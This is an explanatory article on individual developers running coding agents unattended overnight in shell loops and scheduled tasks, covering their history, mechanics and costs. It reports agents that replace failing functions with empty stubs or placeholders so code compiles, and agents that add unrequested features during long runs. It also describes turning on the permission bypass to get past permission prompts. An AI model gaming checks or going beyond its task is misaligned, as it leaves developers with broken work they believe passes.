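# Unattended overnight and looped runs of coding agents by individual developers

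## What unattended runs are and how the practice began

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and reacts to the results until it judges a task finished. Most developers work with one interactively, reading each response before typing the next request. In an unattended run, the agent works with no person watching or available to answer. Since the middle of 2025, some individual developers have left agents running this way for hours on their own computers and accounts, often overnight. They start the agent in the evening, perhaps with a script that restarts it whenever it stops, and look at the result in the morning. The practice spread from a one-line script, and by the summer of 2026 two widely used tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, had built-in commands for it.

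### Inside one session

A session is one continuous run of the agent, from its first instruction until it stops. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code divides the work into three phases that blend together: gathering context, acting, and checking the result. If a user asks the agent to fix failing tests, it might run the test suite, read the errors, find and read the relevant source files, edit them, and run the tests again. The model receives each result as new text, which affects its next step. One request can lead to dozens of such actions.

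The model on its own produces only text. The program around it, called the harness, supplies the tools, permissions and instructions that turn that text into action. Claude Code and Codex are harnesses. When a developer starts Claude Code in a project folder, the agent can run any command the developer could run there, subject to the permissions the developer has set.

A model can use only what fits in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. The conversation, the files the model has read and the output of every command gradually fill this window. Claude Code then condenses the conversation into a summary, which may lose detailed instructions from the beginning. A new session carries over only standing instructions and saved notes. On a long run, unlike a ten-minute fix, the developer therefore has to choose between continuing one session at the risk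 of losing early instructions and starting fresh sessions with a record of progress kept outside the model.

An unattended run produces a set of changed files. The agent can leave them on the developer's disk or submit them as a pull request, a set of proposed code changes that take effect only if someone accepts them. A pull request suits work done while the developer sleeps because the developer can still reject it.

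### Why an agent stops and waits

On its ordinary settings, an agent does not work through the night, for two reasons. The first is the permission prompt, the harness's request that a person approve an action before the agent takes it. In what Anthropic calls Manual mode, Claude Code requests approval for most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, and waits for an answer before continuing. The second is that the model ends its turn with a message reporting that the work is complete or that it needs more information. The harness then returns control to the user, who checks the work and decides what comes next.

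According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode removes the prompts for individual tools, and its /goal command removes the prompts between turns. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user and blocks the risky ones. With /goal, the user sets a finishing condition, and Claude Code starts another turn whenever a model finds that the condition has not been met. In Manual mode, a run with a goal still stops at the first command that needs approval.

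Permission prompts used to be harder to avoid than they are now. Before version 2.1.228, every Claude Code session started in Manual mode unless the user chose otherwise. Since version 2.1.283, terminal sessions have started in auto mode by default. In 2025, developers who wanted a run to last the night commonly used a cruder setting, the permission bypass, which lets the agent act without any permission prompts.

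### Watched, background and unattended

People use "autonomous" for situations that differ widely in how quickly a person can step in. In a watched session, the developer reads the agent's output as it appears. Pressing Escape stops the agent at once, and a typed correction reaches it as soon as the current tool calls finish. A wrong turn wastes a minute or two.

In a background session, the agent works in another window, or with no window, while its owner does something else nearby. Addy Osmani, an engineer who writes about coding agents, reports in *Practical Loop Engineering* (2026) that he uses five to ten agents a day, about five of them at once. He fully delegates documentation and test coverage checks, but closely watches anything that touches authentication, security or finance. A permission prompt in a background session may go unanswered for 15 minutes, and a mistake can grow while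 the owner is looking elsewhere, but the owner is awake and will check on the agent.

In an unattended run, nobody is there to respond to the agent. A permission prompt can leave the machine idle overnight, so the developer has to settle every permission in advance or leave the decision to software. The same applies to questions about what the task means. The agent can also spend hours building on an early error. Osmani (2026) writes in *Loop Engineering* that "a loop running unattended is also a loop making mistakes unattended."

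The tool does not determine which of these situations a developer is in. Osmani runs his agents with the same commands that other people leave running overnight. A single session given a goal and left overnight is unattended even if no script restarts it. A script that restarts the agent every few minutes is a watched run if its owner sits in front of it. Where the agent runs does not determine the situation either. Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide by its Claude Code team, notes that the /loop command, which repeats a prompt at intervals, stops when the computer is switched off. Scheduled tasks on Anthropic's servers need neither the developer's machine nor an open session, and Anthropic lists them as running without permission prompts.

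The same guide sorts loops by what the developer gives up. The developer gives up the checking in turn-based work, the decision to stop in a goal-based loop, the trigger in a time-based loop, and the prompt in a proactive loop. The guide describes only the proactive loop as having "no human in real time." The scheme is useful for design, but it leaves out where the developer is, which matters most once something goes wrong.

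### From a meetup to a plugin, June to December 2025

Coding agents had always worked in a loop, in which the model calls a tool, takes in the result and calls another. In *The Coming Loop* (2026), Ronacher, a programmer who works on a harness called Pi, distinguishes this inner loop from an outer one, in which the harness may send the model back to work after it signals that it is done. Overnight runs came with the outer loop. The inner loop was familiar by March 2024, when the computer scientist Andrew Ng reported that an older model, GPT-3.5, scored up to 95.1% on a standard set of programming problems when it worked in such a loop, compared with 67.0% for the stronger GPT-4 answering in one go.

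Much of the early history comes from one participant, Dex (2026), who wrote *A Brief History of Ralph* for the site of the developer-tools company HumanLayer. Dex recalls a meetup of about 15 people on 19 June 2025, where Geoffrey Huntley, a developer based in Australia, showed a programming language called Cursed that an agent was building for him. Huntley described livestreaming the agent as it coded overnight while he slept. He used the word "overbaking" for what happened when he left it running too long and it added features nobody had requested, such as support for post-quantum cryptography. Dex wrote this six months later and as an admirer, but Huntley's own writing supports the main points.

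That writing was Huntley's (2025) *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, published on 14 July 2025. Huntley named his technique after the hapless boy in *The Simpsons* and reduced it to one line of shell script that repeatedly feeds the same prompt file to a fresh session. The post describes more supervision than its reputation suggests. Huntley warned that users would sometimes wake up to a codebase that does not compile, and have to choose between discarding the night's work and writing new prompts to rescue it. He also wrote that he was "sitting there watching the stream" while the agent built Cursed, looking for bad habits to correct. The founding example of unattended coding was therefore partly supervised, with an expert adjusting the prompt by day and the loop continuing overnight. Huntley thought the method suited only new projects, said he would not use it on an existing codebase,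 and dismissed as "horseshit" the claim that engineers were no longer necessary.

In August 2025 a team at a hackathon held by the start-up investor Y Combinator ran a coding agent in a loop and published a post whose title claimed the agent had "shipped" six code repositories overnight. Dex was one of the post's two writers, and programmers discussed it on the forum Hacker News. Huntley officially launched Cursed in September, after his loop had built it in C, then Rust, then Zig. Interest was still fairly narrow that October, when Dex gave a five-minute talk on the technique to Claude Code and Codex users in San Francisco. Someone asked whether he recommended it, and he said he believed "you should try everything".

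The method got wider attention in the last weeks of the year, when Anthropic released an official Ralph Wiggum plugin for Claude Code and many videos about the method appeared on YouTube. Dex tried the plugin and was disappointed. It failed "in cryptic ways" unless he switched on the permission bypass, probably because the plugin prevented the session from ending but did nothing about permission prompts. His deeper complaint was that it missed the purpose of the original, which was to cut the work into small pieces and give each its own context window, not to run forever. He went back to his five-line scripts.

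### Built-in commands and the call to write loops

Vendors added built-in support within months. *Loop Engineering* (Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues, 2026), a study by software-engineering researchers in Singapore and Heidelberg, reports that Claude Code gained /loop in March 2026, Codex introduced goals with completion conditions that a machine can check in April, and Claude Code and other harnesses added /goal in May. Osmani recalls that in the months before this, he and others tried home-made scripts, mostly on personal projects, where getting stuck did little harm.

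In an interview published on 2 June 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and leads it at Anthropic, said that he no longer prompted Claude, that loops did it for him, and that "my job is to write loops". On 7 June Peter Steinberger, the creator of the open-source agent program OpenClaw, posted that developers should stop prompting their agents and design loops that prompt them. He called the post a "monthly reminder", so he had evidently said it before, but this one had more than eight million views by mid-July. Osmani gave the practice its name, loop engineering, in his essay of the same day, and defined it as replacing yourself as the person who prompts the agent.

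Taken literally, Cherny's claim overstates the change. He later told Business Insider, as relayed by Business Today (2026), that he now talks to a Claude that coordinates others and writes their prompts, so he still gives instructions, but one level further up. His circumstances are also unusual. He works at the company that makes the model and, according to Goldman (2026), has tens of thousands of agents on some days. For a developer paying for a subscription, that scale is at most a point of comparison. Osmani, broadly an enthusiast, warned in his June essay that advice of this sort depends heavily on whether the reader has an unlimited budget for tokens, the units of text by which providers meter use.

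### "A renamed cron job"

Many experienced engineers were unimpressed. One objection that Lulla and colleagues collected was that a loop is simply "a renamed cron job", meaning a command that the computer runs on a schedule. People have used cron jobs for decades for tasks such as overnight backups. The comparison is well supported. Anthropic explains that when a user gives /loop an interval, Claude Code converts it into a cron expression, which is cron's own notation. Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer*, gathered roughly 210 replies from practitioners and concluded that most concrete examples were either cron jobs or programs that an event sets off, such as a failed build. Dex had independently arrived at a similar arrangement. After an agent spent six hours rewriting a project's interface code and the team never merged the result, he began scheduling such loops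 to run once a night, because he preferred waking up to one small improvement rather than fifty.

The objection fits scheduled runs better than the rest. Huntley's script starts a new session as soon as the old one ends, and a goal continues until a model judges its condition met. One commenter in Orosz's discussion said that an agent that merely starts on schedule is "still largely a workflow", and that it becomes a loop when the outcome of one round feeds into the next. Another agreed that the term repackages old ideas but said the novelty was having "a fuzzy worker". An ordinary cron job runs the same command every night, while an agent started at the same hour chooses its own commands and may choose differently from night to night, which is why this commenter thought it needed guardrails. That reply seems right, because the scheduling is old and the difficulty lies in the agent it starts.

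Some sceptics also suspected a commercial motive, because loops use many tokens and AI companies sell tokens. The suspicion is fair, since Cherny works for Anthropic and Steinberger, according to Business Today, works for OpenAI. But a commercial motive does not explain Huntley's and Dex's scripts, which came before the vendors' commands. Dex's script also won out over a vendor's plugin. Ronacher has no doubt that loops are coming, and he resents it. They have worked for him for translating code between languages, running performance experiments and scanning for security flaws, but he has had little success with them for code he cares about.

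Lulla and colleagues reviewed eleven practitioner sources, most of them from that summer, and found no systematic evidence for the claimed benefits; much of the agreement among the sources went back to the same few posts. The term may not last. By July, Orosz thought loop engineering was "as good as obsolete" outside AI infrastructure because the tools now included the commands, and on 17 July Steinberger asked whether everyone had moved on from loops to "graphs". By then, developers had been leaving agents to work overnight for more than a year, and for most of that time the practice had no name.

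## How a looped run works, step by step

Huntley's original loop fits on one line:

`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`

The colon is a command that always succeeds, so the loop never ends by itself. On every pass, `cat` reads a text file named PROMPT.md, and the vertical bar feeds its contents to the coding agent as if a person had typed them. The agent works until it judges the task finished, then exits, and the shell starts it again with the same file. Each pass, called an iteration, is a separate session. The loop can also run other agents. Dex recorded a version from July 2025 that starts Sourcegraph's agent Amp, and Huntley thought any tool would do if it did not cap tool calls and usage. In Claude Code, `claude -p` currently starts a session that nobody types into.

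The line only restarts the agent. Any tests or limits, and the description of what to build, are written in English in the prompt file and the files it refers to, and the model may not follow them.

### The files the agent reads

A Ralph loop runs in a project folder tracked by Git, the program most developers use to record the history of their code. The folder holds the code, the prompt, a set of specifications, a plan and a short file of working instructions.

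Huntley starts with a long conversation with the agent about what he wants, without letting it build anything, and then tells it to write the specifications, one topic to a file. Every later session starts by reading these files, so a mistake in them affects every session. A month into building Cursed, Huntley noticed that his specification for the lexer, the part of a compiler that splits source text into words and symbols, defined the same keyword for two opposing cases. The loop had wasted a lot of time on it. Dex had a similar problem when he wrote half a page about a personal task manager he wanted, had one loop expand it into specifications and another build the program, and read neither the specifications nor the code. The result was poor, and when he went back to the specifications, they were "way off base".

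The plan, which Huntley keeps in a file named fix_plan.md, is a list of unfinished work in order of priority. The agent writes it in a separate planning mode, with its own prompt, and builds nothing in that mode. It uses up to 500 subagents to compare the code with the specifications and look for gaps and placeholders. Subagents are helper agents that each have their own context window and report back to the main agent. The prompt includes a warning that the existing plan may be wrong. Huntley threw the list away several times while building Cursed and ran the planning prompt again to get a new one. This is the file he says he watches "like a hawk".

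AGENT.md contains instructions for compiling and running the project. The agent may add what it learns, such as a command that took several attempts to get right. The Cursed prompt also forbids status reports in this file, presumably because every session has to read whatever accumulates there.

### One iteration

Each session begins the same way, with the model reading the specifications and the plan. It then picks the most important item on the plan and works only on that. Huntley stresses the limit of one item per iteration and leaves the choice to the model, which he finds surprisingly good at judging what matters most. He allows more items as a project becomes more stable. In the prompt he published late in the Cursed project, he asks for the ten most important.

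The agent has to search the existing code before it edits anything. Coding agents navigate a project mostly by text search, and if a search with the wrong words returns nothing, the model may conclude that a feature does not exist and write a second copy of it. Huntley calls this inconsistency the Achilles' heel of the method, and he counters it by instructing the agent not to assume that anything is missing. He advises developers who wake up to duplicate implementations to reword that instruction.

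The agent then writes the code and runs the tests for the part it changed. Huntley lets hundreds of subagents search and write files at once but allows only one to build and test, because the loop depends on rejecting bad code quickly and clearly. He also asks the agent to note next to each test why it exists, because a later session won't have that reasoning and may otherwise delete a test that matters.

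When the tests pass, the agent updates the plan, commits and pushes. A commit is a saved snapshot of the project, and a push copies it to a remote server such as GitHub. The developer can undo a bad night's work by returning the files to an earlier snapshot. The commands in Huntley's prompt include `git add -A`, which adds every new file in the folder to the snapshot. That may explain why he described the Cursed repository as full of garbage, temporary files and binaries. The requirement that tests pass before a commit is again only a sentence in the prompt. If a session commits code that does not compile, the shell line still starts the next session.

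### Three iterations on a small project

In this invented example, a developer wants a command-line program that records household spending. `spend add 12.50 food` should save an expense, `spend list` should print the month's expenses, and `spend total` should add them up by category. In the evening the developer talks this through with the agent, which writes three specification files and a plan with three items. The developer then saves a prompt like the one above, commits everything, starts the loop and goes to bed.

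In the first session, the agent reads the files and picks `add`, since the other commands have nothing to work on until there are saved expenses. It searches for existing code and finds none. It writes one file that saves and loads expenses and another that handles `add`. It first tries to run the tests with the wrong command, then finds the right one and records it in AGENT.md. Once the tests pass, the agent deletes `add` from the plan, commits, pushes and exits.

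The second session has no record of that conversation. The agent takes the test command from AGENT.md, finds two items left on the plan and picks `list`. It searches the code before writing any, finds the loading function and reuses it. Without that search, it might have written a second function that reads the same file slightly differently. While testing, it discovers that an amount typed in the European style, 12,50, gets split across two columns because the program separates columns with commas. The bug is unrelated to listing, so the agent adds it to the top of the plan, finishes `list` and commits.

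The third session opens a plan with two lines, the comma bug and `total`, and chooses the bug because totals calculated from damaged amounts would be wrong. It writes a test that fails, adds a comment explaining the European format, fixes the saving function, reruns the tests, removes the bug from the plan and commits.

| After | fix_plan.md | Program and tests | AGENT.md | Commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
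| The evening's preparation | `add`, `list`, `total` | Nothing yet | How to start the program | 1 |
| Iteration 1 | `list`, `total` | `add`, with saving and loading | Also how to run the tests | 2 |
| Iteration 2 | Comma bug, `total` | `list` as well | Unchanged | 3 |
| Iteration 3 | `total` | Saving repaired, with a test for commas | Unchanged | 4 |

The table shows everything the sessions share except the prompt and the specifications, which do not change. A fourth session would build `total` and leave the plan empty, and the script would then start a fifth.

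### Why every session starts empty

Huntley restarts because output gets worse as the context window fills. He estimates that about 170,000 tokens are usable and advises using as few of them as possible. In another post, he reported that quality dropped at between 147,000 and 152,000 tokens on Claude 3.7, which had an advertised window of 200,000. Both figures are one experienced user's impressions of models from 2025. Anthropic now lists windows of up to a million tokens, depending on the model, so these numbers are out of date, and it's unclear from Huntley's posts whether output still gets worse as the larger windows fill.

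A long job can also fill a context window of almost any size with material of no lasting use. When Huntley was first getting the Cursed compiler to work, the compilation errors alone were enough to fill Claude's window. He gave the error file to Gemini, Google's model, and asked it for a plan that the loop could follow. He also uses subagents so that the main session's window fills more slowly. They do bulky work, such as reading test output, and return only a summary.

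Huntley admits that restarting is wasteful, because every session reads the specifications again. A restart also discards a bad idea only if the agent hasn't written it down. Once the idea is in the plan, every following session starts from it. The method therefore moves the developer's attention from the conversation to the files, so Huntley's habit of deleting the plan makes sense.

In the newer loops, too, the model starts each run with no memory of earlier ones and relies on a saved record. In Osmani's morning routine, a text file or project board lists what the agents tried, what passed and what is still open, and the next day's run continues from there.

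### Overbaking

A Ralph loop has no way to detect that the program is finished. Huntley says a developer may find the work "under baked, baked, or baked with unspecified latent behaviours", and that these behaviours are sometimes quite nice. The last state is the overbaking that gave Cursed its post-quantum cryptography.

The prompts help explain how this happens. Each session is told to find the most important remaining task, and the model can always propose one. The planning prompt for Cursed also asks the agent to consider which modules the standard library lacks and to write any missing specifications. The agent therefore writes some of the requirements that later sessions check the code against, so the remaining work can grow as fast as the loop completes it. In the household example, a planning session that finds the list empty might well decide that the spending program needs currency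 conversion.

A fixed target makes a difference. In Dex's six-hour rewrite of interface code, the prompt told the agent to make the code match a written standard. When he checked on it, the agent claimed to have finished, so he stopped it. He concluded from the failed task manager that a developer who does not know the desired end state, or how to test for it, will also not know what to do when the loop is done.

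The simplest protection is to replace the endless `while` loop with a counter that stops the script after a set number of sessions, such as twenty. The counter can't detect whether the work is done, but it limits how much unrequested work the agent can do while the developer sleeps.

### Other ways to restart the agent

The Ralph loop is one of at least six ways developers now keep an agent running without typing. These differ in what starts an iteration, whether the agent gets a fresh context, where it runs and what stops it.

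Anthropic's Ralph plugin for Claude Code relied on a Stop hook. A hook is a script or prompt that the harness runs at a fixed point, and a Stop hook runs whenever the agent tries to end its turn and can send it back to work. The conversation therefore keeps growing, which was Dex's main complaint. He also disliked that the plugin tracked its state in a text file and applied the hook to every Claude session in the folder until the user disabled it. Deleting the file too early broke Claude Code in that project.

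The `/goal` command works on the same principle. According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, it is a wrapper around a Stop hook that lasts for one session. A small, fast model checks the condition and returns one of three verdicts: met, not yet met, or impossible. If the verdict is "not yet met", the model's reason becomes guidance for the next turn. Either of the other verdicts ends the goal. The loop also stops if the agent answers several times in a row without using any tool. If a background command keeps the goal waiting, Claude Code sends the agent to check on it after 30 minutes, again an hour later, and again two hours after that. An idle session gets no more than three of these check-ins until the user types something, so if a command hangs at midnight and the agent doesn't deal with it at any of them, the check-ins stop at about 3:30 a.m.

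`/loop` repeats a prompt on a timer. According to Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule*, the prompt fires inside the open session, between turns, so each repetition inherits the earlier conversation. If the user gives no interval, the agent picks a delay between one minute and one hour, and may end the loop when it considers the task complete. With a fixed interval, the loop continues until the user cancels it or until seven days have passed, when it fires one last time and deletes itself. Anthropic presents this as a limit on how long a forgotten loop can run. Osmani had mistakenly been telling people that loops expired after three days.

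A local cron job, the arrangement Dex settled on, starts a new session with fresh context at a set time and keeps doing so until someone removes the entry. The methods can also be combined. `claude -p` accepts a goal and runs it to completion in one command, so a cron entry can use it to start a new session each night. Osmani gives the example of a daily `/loop` that checks GitHub for reported bugs and, if it finds one, uses `/goal` to work on a fix until the local tests pass.

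The cloud version has changed most. Anthropic launched it as routines in April 2026, in *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026), and now calls it cloud scheduled tasks. A schedule, a call from another program or a GitHub event can start a run, but a schedule can do so at most once an hour. Each run normally gets a new session and a fresh copy of the code on Anthropic's servers, though a run inside one of Anthropic's "projects" can continue an earlier thread. The schedule continues until the user turns it off.

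| Method | What starts an iteration | Fresh context | Where it runs | What halts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ralph loop | The previous session exits | Yes | The machine running the script | The developer, or a shutdown |
| Stop-hook plugin | The agent tries to end its turn | No | The open session | The hook's own rule, or disabling the plugin |
| `/goal` | A turn ends with the condition unmet | No | The open session, local or cloud | A verdict of met or impossible, certain errors, or `/goal clear` |
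| `/loop` | An interval passes | No | An open session on the developer's machine | The user, the agent if it sets its own pace, closing the session, or seven days |
| Local cron job | The clock | Yes | The developer's machine | Removing the entry |
| Cloud scheduled task | The clock, another program or a GitHub event | Usually | Anthropic's servers | Turning it off |

Local and cloud loops also differ in whether each run starts from the previous run's work, which the table doesn't show. On the developer's own disk, the second session of the spending program finds the first session's code. Unless the prompt directs otherwise, a cloud run starts from the project's default branch, the main line of its history, and pushes its work to a separate branch. Until someone merges that branch, the next run starts from the old code and the old plan. Three nightly runs of the spending program without a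 merge could produce three versions of `add`. For cloud runs to build on each other, the developer has to merge every morning, tell the agent which branch to continue, or keep the plan outside the repository.

Codex has many of the same features. Osmani writes that the developer chooses an automation's project, prompt and frequency, and whether it runs in their own checkout or a separate working copy. Codex sends findings to an inbox and automatically archives runs that find nothing.

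### What stops a run from outside

A loop with no stop condition still runs into the provider's usage limits. In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits for its Pro and Max subscriptions, to start in late August, saying in part that some of its keenest users were running Claude Code "continuously in the background, 24/7" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Anthropic called these uses remarkable and said it wanted to enable them, but that a few were very costly. One customer had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan". Anthropic expected the limits to apply to fewer than 5% of subscribers. An email to subscribers, which VentureBeat quoted, added that round-the-clock use was affecting capacity for everyone.

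How long a loop could run under those limits depended on the model. Anthropic told users of Max 20x, its largest plan at the time, to expect 240 to 480 hours a week of Sonnet 4 and 24 to 40 hours of Opus 4, the stronger model. Running one loop for eight hours every night takes 56 hours a week. On Sonnet 4 that left allowance to spare, but on Opus 4 the loop would run out after three to five nights, with nothing left for daytime work. Running several instances at once would use up either allowance sooner.

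The plans have since changed, and Anthropic now lists the allowances as multiples of the Pro plan's. Max gives five times Pro's weekly allowance and Ultra gives ten times. Pro and Max, but not Ultra, also have a five-hour limit, which can interrupt a night's work even when most of the weekly allowance is left. A loop that starts at 11 p.m. with several subagents may reach that limit by 1 a.m.

What happens next depends on the method. The shell line does not check why a session ended, so it may keep starting sessions that fail immediately until the allowance returns. A goal stays active after a rate limit or an overloaded server. It clears if the credit balance runs out, the login fails, the model becomes unavailable, or the conversation outgrows the context window and Claude Code cannot condense it. A person then has to fix the cause and set the goal again. Anthropic rejects cloud runs until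 the usage window resets, unless the user has turned on usage credits, in which case the runs continue and are billed at a metered price.

Cloud schedules also limit the number of runs. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* described a daily limit for each account that didn't count one-off runs. The current version describes hourly limits instead, which do count one-off runs and can't be extended with usage credits. GitHub events above the limit are lost. If a user's GitHub connection expires, the schedule skips its runs for up to 72 hours and then switches itself off.

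Budgets that the developer sets are less strict than they look. Anthropic suggests limiting a goal with a phrase such as "or stop after 20 turns". The agent reports its progress toward that limit, and the small model decides from the conversation whether the limit has been reached, so the cap depends on both models counting correctly. Osmani's example goal also tells the agent to abort after two consecutive turns without improvement. The command's status view shows the tokens used so far, but this helps only if the developer is awake to check it. A prepaid balance for the API, which charges by the token, is a stricter budget if automatic top-ups are off.

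Anthropic's desktop app runs local scheduled tasks only while the app is open and the computer is awake. `/loop` needs an open session, and closing the terminal ends it unless the user has first moved the session to the background. If several turns fall due while the agent is busy, the prompt fires only once, when the agent is free. Ordinary cron does nothing while a laptop sleeps, and a Ralph script freezes, so a developer who closes the lid at night ends the run or, at best, postpones it until the laptop wakes.

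A Ralph loop can recover from a crashed session on its own. If one session dies halfway through the comma bug, only that iteration is lost. The earlier commits are safe, the plan still lists the bug, and the script starts another session, which may find a half-finished repair on disk. If the whole machine restarts, the script stops and nothing starts it again. A goal continues only when its owner resumes the session, and its counts of turns, time and spending then reset to zero.

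### What a night costs

Neither of Huntley's two essays on the method gives an hourly cost. In *everything is a ralph loop* (January 2026), he claimed only that a loop could develop software for less than a fast-food worker's wage. The figure attributed to him is about $10 an hour, which is good enough as a working assumption. At that rate, an eight-hour night costs $80 and thirty nights cost $2,400.

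Anthropic sells its Max plan for $100 a month, which is what ten hours of looping would cost at $10 an hour. With eight-hour nights, the plan pays for itself during the second night, and a month of nights at metered prices would cost 24 times as much as the subscription. This comparison overstates the plan's value, because the plan sells an allowance rather than hours, and a heavy loop can exhaust the allowance well before the month ends. Still, the price gap explains why individual developers loop on subscriptions and why providers object. One loop running day and night for thirty days would cost $7,200 at $10 an hour, so the customer who used tens of thousands of dollars' worth on a $200 plan was probably running several agents at once, or a model that costs much more than $10 an hour.

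The price of such runs on a subscription has been uncertain during 2026. The Decoder reported in May that from 15 June Anthropic would stop counting programmatic use, including `claude -p`, against subscription limits and instead deduct it at full API rates from a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200. At $10 an hour, the credit would have covered two to twenty hours a month, so even the largest would have lasted less than three nights. Interactive use of Claude Code was to stay on the old terms, so the change would have affected shell loops but apparently not a goal set in an open session.

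Anthropic suspended the plan on the day it was due to start. As of 7 October, according to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, `claude -p` still draws on the subscription when the user signs in with a subscription plan. Max, Ultra and Team subscribers now also get monthly API credits, worth $100 on Max. At the assumed rate, $100 pays for another 1.25 nights.

An hourly average for 2026 would in any case hide a wide spread. The cost depends on the model, how much each session reads before it starts and, above all, the use of subagents. Osmani notes that subagents use more tokens because each does its own model and tool work. The same shell line can start a loop that works through a household spending program one file at a time or one that may call on 500 subagents. Developers can measure their own rate with `/goal`, which reports the time elapsed and the tokens used.

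How a developer pays also affects how long the loop runs. With metered pricing, every iteration after the work is finished adds to the bill, so the developer has a reason to set a stop condition before going to bed. On a flat plan, extra iterations cost nothing until the developer reaches the usage limit, and any allowance left at the end of the week is lost. Letting the loop run until morning can therefore seem economical, even if the useful work ended hours earlier.

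## What developers hand over and what comes back

Published accounts of unattended runs describe six kinds of work: writing a new program, porting an existing one to another programming language, reorganising code, clearing a list of small tasks, routine maintenance, and machine-learning experiments. In nearly every case the person who started the run also wrote the account. These accounts show what people try and how they set up the runs, but they are a poor guide to how often the runs succeed.

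### New programs

Huntley's language Cursed is the best-known program to come out of a loop. According to Dex, it had a standard library and a compiler written in Cursed itself by the time it launched. Writing a language's compiler in that language is a demanding test, because the language has to be complete enough to support a large program. Huntley wanted to prove that a model could create a language absent from its training data and then write programs in it, and if Dex's description is right, it could. Neither man addresses whether anyone uses Cursed for their own work.

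Individual nights went less well. Some mornings the code did not compile, and Huntley also kept finding placeholders, which are functions that compile but do little or nothing. He thinks models write them because training rewards code that compiles. His prompt uses capital letters to forbid placeholders, but he warns that the model may ignore this in the early days. When placeholders appear, he runs the planning prompt again. He tells readers to expect a new project to come out about 90% done.

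Dex's task manager, built from specifications he had not read, failed, and he dismissed it as a Saturday-morning toy. He concluded that people who are still exploring what they want probably should not use a Ralph loop. On 1 January 2026 he and Huntley ran loops on a livestream to build a tool called Kustomark, which Dex said he needed for projects his company was exploring. Five days later the loops had produced several repositories, but Dex still had to evaluate them and did not yet know which, if any, solved his problem.

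A comparison of two web browser projects suggests that the amount of code a run produces is a poor measure of its success. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had thousands of agents work in parallel on a browser, and they produced about 1.6 million lines of Rust. According to Willison (2026), a developer known as embedding-shapes was so annoyed by the hype that they steered a single Codex agent for three days and got a 20,000-line program that displays web pages. The two browsers are not equivalent, but the second took about an eightieth of the code.

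### Ports between languages

In a port, the agent rewrites a program in another programming language or for another framework. The original program defines the correct behavior, so the developer has much less to specify.

The August 2025 hackathon produced the most widely quoted overnight ports. *repomirror*, by yonom, dexhorthy and colleagues, lists four builders, including Dex. They ran Claude Code in a bare shell loop with the permission bypass on, according to *RepoMirror* (2026), a summary of their write-up. Each agent kept progress notes in a folder and committed after every file it changed. The agents made about 1,100 commits across six codebases for roughly $800 in total. The Hacker News discussion, *We put a coding agent in a while loop* (2025), gives a rate of $10.50 an hour per agent. At that rate, $800 covers about 76 hours, or nearly 13 per codebase, which is consistent with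 six agents running in parallel for one long night.

The team lists seven projects in *simonsays*, not all of them ports. Three move an existing library to another language or interface framework, such as a Python version of an AI toolkit from the hosting company Vercel. For two others, open versions of the products Convex and Dedalus, the agents worked from the products' documentation. The team describes the projects as maintained but doesn't mention who uses them, so "shipped" in the post's title seems to mean that the code was on GitHub by morning.

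Many programmers who read the post were wary. One, VincentEvans, predicted a new kind of job that would combine legacy code with "toxic site cleanup". Another objected to treating such code as a prototype, because in practice companies declare the prototype good enough and put it into production. These are predictions about the method in general, and neither commenter claims to have tested the six repositories.

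Jarred Sumner's port of Bun is much better documented, but it took place inside a company and serves here only as a comparison. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside the browser, and Claude Code is built on it. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner, who works there, used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig code into Rust between 3 and 14 May. Sumner ran about 50 looped workflows, with up to 64 agents working at once, and puts the cost at around $165,000 at API prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

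The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that writing the new code took about two days. Most of the remaining time went into getting it to compile, run and pass Bun's tests. The team had written those tests in TypeScript, so the same tests could check either version, and they include more than a million checks of Bun's behaviour. Before merging, Sumner confirmed by hand that the tests were running and that the agents had not skipped any.

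Sumner also reports several failures. After a trial on three files, he started the process on all 1,448, and within about two minutes the agents were undoing each other's work with Git commands. Later, agents told to make every component compile replaced the failing functions with empty stubs, the same behavior Huntley complains about. The machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times. The finished port introduced 19 known regressions, meaning things that had worked before and no longer did, and Sumner says the team has fixed all of them.

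Bun's port to Rust was only partly unattended, if at all. Sumner says he spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and having Claude adjust the workflows. According to his commit log, the agents also made 944 commits between midnight and 5 a.m. on 6 May, but he doesn't say whether he was awake. Claude Code has used the Rust version since a release on 17 June, and Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed". In July, Willison found the number of a Bun version that had not yet been officially released in his copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that it uses the port.

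A second company port did run overnight. Vaughan, in *The Overnight Agent*, retells how Checkly had one Claude Code agent rewrite in Go a service that handled 92 million messages a day. The agent wrote 13,000 lines by morning. Before it started, the team had recorded the old service's outputs and built a program to compare the new service's outputs with them byte for byte. That program imitated three message queues, while the real system used eighteen in each region, and the agent got the logic for retrying failed messages wrong in the part the program didn't cover. Checkly moved its free customers over first and reported no incidents in production. GitHub Next, a research group at GitHub, is using a loop to port the data-analysis library pandas to TypeScript, one feature at a time, under a rule that no existing test may start to fail.

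### Refactors

A refactor reorganises code without changing what the program does. The best-documented one by an individual is Dex's rewrite of his company's interface code in August 2025. He prepared for it more carefully than for his task manager. He spent half an hour with Claude drafting a standard for code that uses React, a library for building interfaces, and another half hour improving it with an engineer who knew React better than he did. The agent wrote its own plan and worked through it in six hours.

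Dex's colleagues responded mostly positively, but the pull request soon conflicted with changes to the same code, and he closed it without merging. He concluded that "code is cheap", so it is easier to run the loop again on the current code than to resolve the conflicts. That may be true of writing the code, but someone still has to review the output of every new run. Larger changes take longer to review, and the underlying code changes more in the meantime. Dex eventually settled on one small refactor a night, which addresses both problems.

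### Clearing a backlog

Developers keep lists of bugs and requested features, and on GitHub each entry is called an issue. A long list of small, separate issues suits a loop, because each session can work on one and then exit.

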